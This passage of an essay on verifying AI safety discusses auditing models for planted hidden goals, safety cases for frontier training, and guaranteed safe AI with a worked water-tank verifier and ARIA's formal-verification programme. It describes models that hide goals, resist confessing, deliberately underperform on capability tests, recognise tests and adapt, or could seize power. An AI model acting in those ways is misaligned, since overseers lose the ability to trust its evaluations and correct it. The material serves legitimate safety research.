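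The investigator was an AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. In this tool, a second AI wrote varied opening passages, and the model continued them as plain text instead of replying as an assistant. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped with some models but did less well overall.

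Individual results varied widely around the averages. With chat alone, the investigator discovered a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring too much to users in only 17. When it could also read the results of another automated auditor, called Petri, it discovered the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. The best tool found more than 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from documents, but its advantage largely disappeared for models that had learned from examples and had the stricter training against confession. This is a problem for anyone auditing an ordinary model, because they don't know how an unwanted goal would have got there or which tool would suit it.

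Even so, an audit can provide evidence that ordinary tests do not. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal, and that an audit detects such goals 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to 4.5%. That is an improvement, but still a much higher risk than people would want if the goal could be catastrophic.

Real audits may do better or worse than this. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is a small model, would probably find more. But Sheshadri and colleagues knew the right answer and could pick it out from ten guesses, while the auditors of an ordinary model would have to work out which guess was right, if any. A model with a goal of its own might also do more to hide it than one that had only learned not to confess.

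### Safety cases

Engineers in other dangerous industries write a safety case rather than expecting one test to settle whether a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Six industries in the UK use safety cases, according to *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers could write them for advanced AI.

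*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the argument that it meets them, the evidence for that argument, and the scope within which it applies. For an AI that books hospital appointments, the objective might be that it never reveals a patient's medical records, and the argument might be that it has no access to them. The evidence would be the computer's permission settings and experts' failed attempts to get around them. The scope would cover the AI only until the hospital connected it to another system.

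This argument works whatever the AI's goals are, so nobody has to verify that the AI is Friendly. AISI has worked on a related argument, the inability argument, which claims that an AI is unable to cause a certain harm. Such arguments depend on tests of ability, and an AI might do badly on these tests on purpose. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on this possibility in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Inability arguments also become less useful as AI improves, and developers then have to rely more on containment, monitoring or evidence about the AI's goals.

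OpenAI adopted the idea for training as well as deployment. On 28 September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models eight days earlier, after a research model gained limited internet access.

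*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 (Bu) for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's guidelines, which cover training for alignment, containment and monitoring. OpenAI plans to have a member of another team look for flaws in each case, estimate the risk independently and write a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, any one of whom can stop the run. Developers must also track whether a model recognises tests and adapts its behaviour to them. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company starts a plan to pause every run it affects.

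A dissent is a sensible precaution because people who have spent months on an argument are likely to miss its mistakes. But the argument can't be much better than its evidence. Aircraft engineers have well-understood physics and decades of accident records, while AI developers have tests that a model may recognise as tests and audits that miss many planted goals. OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

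Outsiders also have difficulty judging a safety case when the company that wants to train the model writes the argument, supplies the evidence and employs the reviewers. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described further reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. The same month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work on site to evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication of the results.

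## The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

The safety case for the hospital's booking AI holds regardless of the AI's goals, because it relies on permission settings. Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals that apply the same idea to an AI's effects on the world, using mathematical proof instead of permission settings. It is the most developed answer so far to the claim that Friendliness cannot be verified, although its supporters no longer try to verify the AI's character.

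### Proofs about actions

Tegmark and Omohundro propose in *Provably safe systems* that an AI should have to prove that an action is safe before taking it. Another machine can check the proof even if nobody knows whether the AI is aligned. They want secure hardware to do the checking, so that a computer chip would run only programs that come with a proof of compliance, and a drone would take off only after its request had passed the check. In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory synthesise its DNA and spread it with drones. Checks on the design software, the laboratory's equipment and the drones would each give people a chance to stop the attack.

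*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turned such ideas into a general framework with three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings, including what the designers are unsure about. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that an output meets the specification if the world model is right. Other people can check this certificate, which may show that a violation is impossible or put an upper limit on its probability.

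The AI cannot act directly, because the verifier must approve each output first. As with the filter Melo and colleagues proposed, the guarantee covers what the AI does, regardless of how it works internally. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that world models will often be easier to understand than the AIs, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strong player's strategy.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible specifications by how much safety each would provide. A group of people judging the AI by intuition ranks near the bottom. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as a robot never hitting anything, rank in the middle. A specification that encodes everything humans might want in every situation ranks at the top. Nobody has anything like this, so practical work focuses on limited properties.

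### A water tank

Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a town's water tank. The AI decides how much to pump each minute to save electricity, and nobody understands how it decides. The specification is that the water level must always stay between 1 and 9 metres.

In the world model, the gauge is accurate to within 0.1 metres. Each minute, the pump can raise the level by any amount from 0 to 1 metre, and the town's water use lowers it by between 0.2 and 0.6 metres. Pumping and use are both steady within each minute. The model allows any amount of water use in that range in any minute, rather than predicting how much people will use. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach, called nondeterminism, for modelling people, because it requires a guarantee to hold for every behaviour in the range.

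Let *r* be the gauge reading and *u* the amount of pumping that the AI proposes. The verifier considers the worst cases:

- The level is highest if the gauge reads 0.1 too low and people use only 0.2. It is then *r* + 0.1 + *u* − 0.2, which must be at most 9.
- The level is lowest if the gauge reads 0.1 too high and people use 0.6. It is then *r* − 0.1 + *u* − 0.6, which must be at least 1.

Both conditions hold exactly when *r* + *u* is between 1.7 and 9.1, so the verifier approves a proposal only if the sum is in that range. If the gauge reads 8.5 and the AI proposes 0.9 because electricity is cheap, the sum is 9.4 and the verifier rejects the proposal. It would approve 0.5.

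When the verifier rejects a proposal, a simple backup controller takes over for that minute. It pumps 0.8 if the reading is below 5 and nothing otherwise. As long as the true level is between 1 and 9, the reading is between 0.9 and 9.1. If the reading is below 5, *r* + *u* is between 1.7 and 5.8. If it is 5 or more, *r* + *u* equals the reading, which is at most 9.1. The backup therefore always passes the verifier's test. So if the level starts within its limits, it will still be within them a minute later, and by induction it will stay within them forever.

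This proof contains no premise about the AI. If the AI can act only by proposing an amount of pumping, even a superintelligence with the goal of flooding the town could not disrupt the water level more than a random number generator could.

The proof also assumes that the pump responds correctly to commands, that the tank doesn't leak, and that nobody uses more water than the model allows. If firefighters drew 1.5 metres in a minute, the level could fall below 1 metre even if the proof contained no errors. The engineers could widen the range to include 1.5, but the model would then allow the town to use water faster than the pump could supply it. No controller could guarantee the lower limit in that case, and the engineers would learn that they needed a bigger pump.

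The specification has gaps too. When the tank is half full, the verifier approves any amount of pumping, so the AI could switch between full power and none every minute until the pump wore out. Someone would have to foresee this and add a rule to prevent it.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong at each step, a guarantee proven for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. For the tank, a one-in-a-million chance of error per minute guarantees only a 59% chance of staying safe for a year, while one in a billion guarantees 99.95%. They also suggest verifying a system for a limited period, and monitoring it so that a backup can take control when observations stop fitting the model.

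Engineers would have to estimate *ε* from observations, so the proposal still requires testing. But they would be measuring the town's water use instead of testing the AI's behaviour, which is an advantage because townspeople have no motive to use less water while somebody is measuring. This advantage shrinks when the AI has more ways to act, because an AI with bad goals could look for situations in which the model is wrong. An error rate measured under ordinary conditions would then be too low.

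### ARIA's programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest attempt described here to put the proposal into practice. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple, its first director, hoped that this would build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) announced that nine British teams would work on guarantees for safety-critical uses. One team, which studied supply chains for medicines, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the industry's processes.

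The plan has changed considerably since then. ARIA had intended to fund a dedicated team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. In a November interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said that ARIA had cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed because general-purpose AI would probably develop the necessary abilities anyway. In 2026 the agency also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and moved its applied work to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had depended partly on the possibility that companies would not make dangerous AI openly available, but events had shown otherwise.

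Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives a further reason in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's new plan of May 2026: timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme has moved the £18 million for specialised AI into an open-source toolkit for writing and checking formal models, and is due to end in late 2027. As of December 2026, ARIA is also funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

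Part of the toolkit is for controllers that are themselves neural networks, for which an ordinary proof may be infeasible. Ammann proposes having an AI search for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but much easier to check. A standard example is a Lyapunov function, which is like the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl. If friction ensures that the marble's energy never increases, and it starts with too little energy to reach the rim, we know it will never escape without having to calculate its path. For a power grid, an AI could learn a function that plays the role of energy, and a small, trusted checker would confirm that the controller never lets its value increase.

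With these changes, the programme has stopped trying to win agreement that all powerful AI should work behind a gatekeeper, which was the part of the plan most relevant to a superintelligence. The changes do not show that guarantees for physical systems are impossible, and ARIA does not give that as a reason for them.

### The falling cost of proof

ARIA's choice of cybersecurity follows the earlier success of seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers proved correct. A kernel is the core program that controls what other programs may do. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including attacks on a helicopter that can carry a crew. But verifying seL4 took 20 person-years, so few other projects could do the same.

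Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that this obstacle is disappearing. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any makes it crash. Claude had to prove that a test would never find a crash, however long it ran.

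EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test programs and every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. The proofs apply to the compiled code, which contains the instructions that a chip executes, and they rely on formal models of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of chip.

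OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a total of about 180 million lines for Rocq, a proof checker comparable to Lean. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed.

The comparison with seL4 is not quite fair, because it is easier to prove that a program never crashes than to prove that it does everything its designers intended. A library for unpacking compressed files could return the wrong output every time without crashing. Claude also proved a result of the stronger kind, that the Linux kernel's code for one compression format follows the published standard.

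RISC-V chips are less common than the x86 chips in most personal computers, but proofs are starting to cover x86 programs too. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented the first published proof that covers a complete run of an ordinary 64-bit x86 program on Linux.

These results matter to guaranteed safe AI because a gatekeeper is also software. An AI that could crash or take control of the verifier would not need to pass its checks. The results also support a prediction by Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote in 2023 that the two hardest steps were producing the code and producing the proofs, and that AI would soon make both routine. They wanted humans to keep control of another step, deciding what the code should do.

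That step is still error-prone. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) checked a benchmark that tests whether AI can write programs with proofs. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, although its builders had approved every entry. Specifying that a program never crashes is much easier. People had also already written the tests for the 123 libraries, but nobody has comparable tests for Friendliness.

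Making proofs easier to produce does not make their assumptions true. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzz tests of a compression program that had a correctness proof in Lean. The tests made the program write past the end of its allotted memory. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses. The proof relied on the runtime being correct.

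### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson had predicted roughly this pattern two years earlier, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024). He expected AI to help with proofs but saw little sign that it would soon help much with world models and specifications, which he thought were the hardest parts. He concluded that formal verification would not provide strong guarantees against the major threats from AI in the near term.

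His basic objection is that people can prove things about symbols but not about the world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software, but they had not proved that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of that risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

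Dalrymple and colleagues agree that a guarantee is only as good as its world model, and they allow for probabilistic guarantees. Dickson replies that such figures are estimates, and that people would not be satisfied with a machine with even a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen. These figures are estimates, but estimates can still be very useful. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better engineering theory has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade, without any proof that a particular bridge will stand.

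Dalrymple and colleagues answer Goertzel's worry about incomplete physics by suggesting that a specification can require the system to stay within the conditions where current theories are accurate. Such a requirement works well for a pump but would be harder to enforce on a superintelligence that discovered new physics.

Dickson next objects that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict precisely what a new virus would do to people, he argues, researchers would have to simulate a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, specially simplified cell. A commenter under the essay called this objection a straw man, because a DNA synthesiser has a much narrower task. It could compare each order with a list of known pathogens and refuse any match. A proof about that check would need no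 biology, because the check only compares text.

The commenter is right about known pathogens, but a capable AI could design a harmful sequence that is not on any list. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious system that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below some limit. Dickson's objection applies to this system. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that it would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A cautious verifier could approve only sequences already known to be harmless, but researchers could not use it to make new medicines.

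Even a perfect model of human biology would need data about particular humans. Dickson notes that a team at Google took years to map a millionth of one brain and produced 1,400 terabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take over a billion terabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise the problem in a footnote and recommend inferring the missing facts from observations, while allowing generously for uncertainty. In the water tank example, the verifier doesn't need the exact level if it is given the gauge's largest possible error. This approach works less well when nobody can put a useful limit on the error. If people know only that a new drug might be harmless or fatal, a verifier that allows for both possibilities has to reject it.

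Dickson adds that harm to people is hard to define. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context, and a chatbot's developers can't know where its answers will end up. Dalrymple and colleagues concede the difficulty, and consider instead requiring that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful. But verifying this would require a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs, which would bring back the problem of inspecting a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that AI could help people write better specifications, for example by finding cases in which two versions of a specification give different verdicts. That would make mistakes easier to notice, but people would still have to decide which verdict was right.

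Finally, someone who has a proof about a machine must know that the proof describes the machine they are using. A DNA synthesiser may have a hidden defect, and a person using a chatbot over the internet cannot see what system is running. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, which would help with the synthesiser and perhaps with the chatbot. Ammann lists the general problem among those that ARIA's programme still has to work on.

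Dalrymple and colleagues offer two broader replies. One is that an AI could seize power only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This is true, but the AI's model might be in a form that nobody can read. The AI would also need to find only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to rule out every harmful one.

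Their other reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to a developer's unstated assumptions. They also argue that if no world model is accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets a specification, then presumably nothing can ensure it. A sceptic could accept that argument and conclude that a specification as broad as Friendliness is unverifiable.

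### What the guarantee replaces

Guaranteed safe AI does not refute the unverifiability claim. The proof about the water tank is the same whether the AI wants to help the town or destroy it, so it provides no evidence that the AI is Friendly. Supporters of the proposal replace Friendliness with the narrower property that certain actions will not have certain effects if certain assumptions are true. People can verify that property, and progress in 2026 has made this much easier.

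The guarantee is closest to Goertzel's physical Friendliness, since it concerns the AI's effects and not its motives. Yudkowsky wanted proofs about the AI's reasoning because he thought the outside world was too hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues do want to model the outside world, partly because they find the AI's reasoning too hard to understand. If they had an accurate enough world model and used their most ambitious specification, which includes everything humans might want, their proof would amount to a proof of physical Friendliness. Dickson's objections are mostly reasons to doubt that anyone can produce such a model and specification, and they have much less force against a specification about a pump.

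The narrower property is enough for some purposes. If the AI at the waterworks were malicious, the town would lose some electricity and perhaps a pump, but it would still have water. People could use many AIs in this way without determining whether any of them was Friendly. The method is least helpful for an AI that advises governments, runs companies or talks to millions of people, because almost any of its outputs might be harmful in some circumstances. A verifier strict enough to block every harmful output would probably block most of the useful ones too.

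Hatfield-Dodds doubts that AI under such restrictions could compete with generally capable AI. This matters because a gatekeeper protects people only from the AI it is applied to. To solve this problem, Tegmark and Omohundro propose a worldwide standard under which powerful hardware would run only programs that come with a proof. That would require the kind of international agreement that Ammann no longer expects to come in time.
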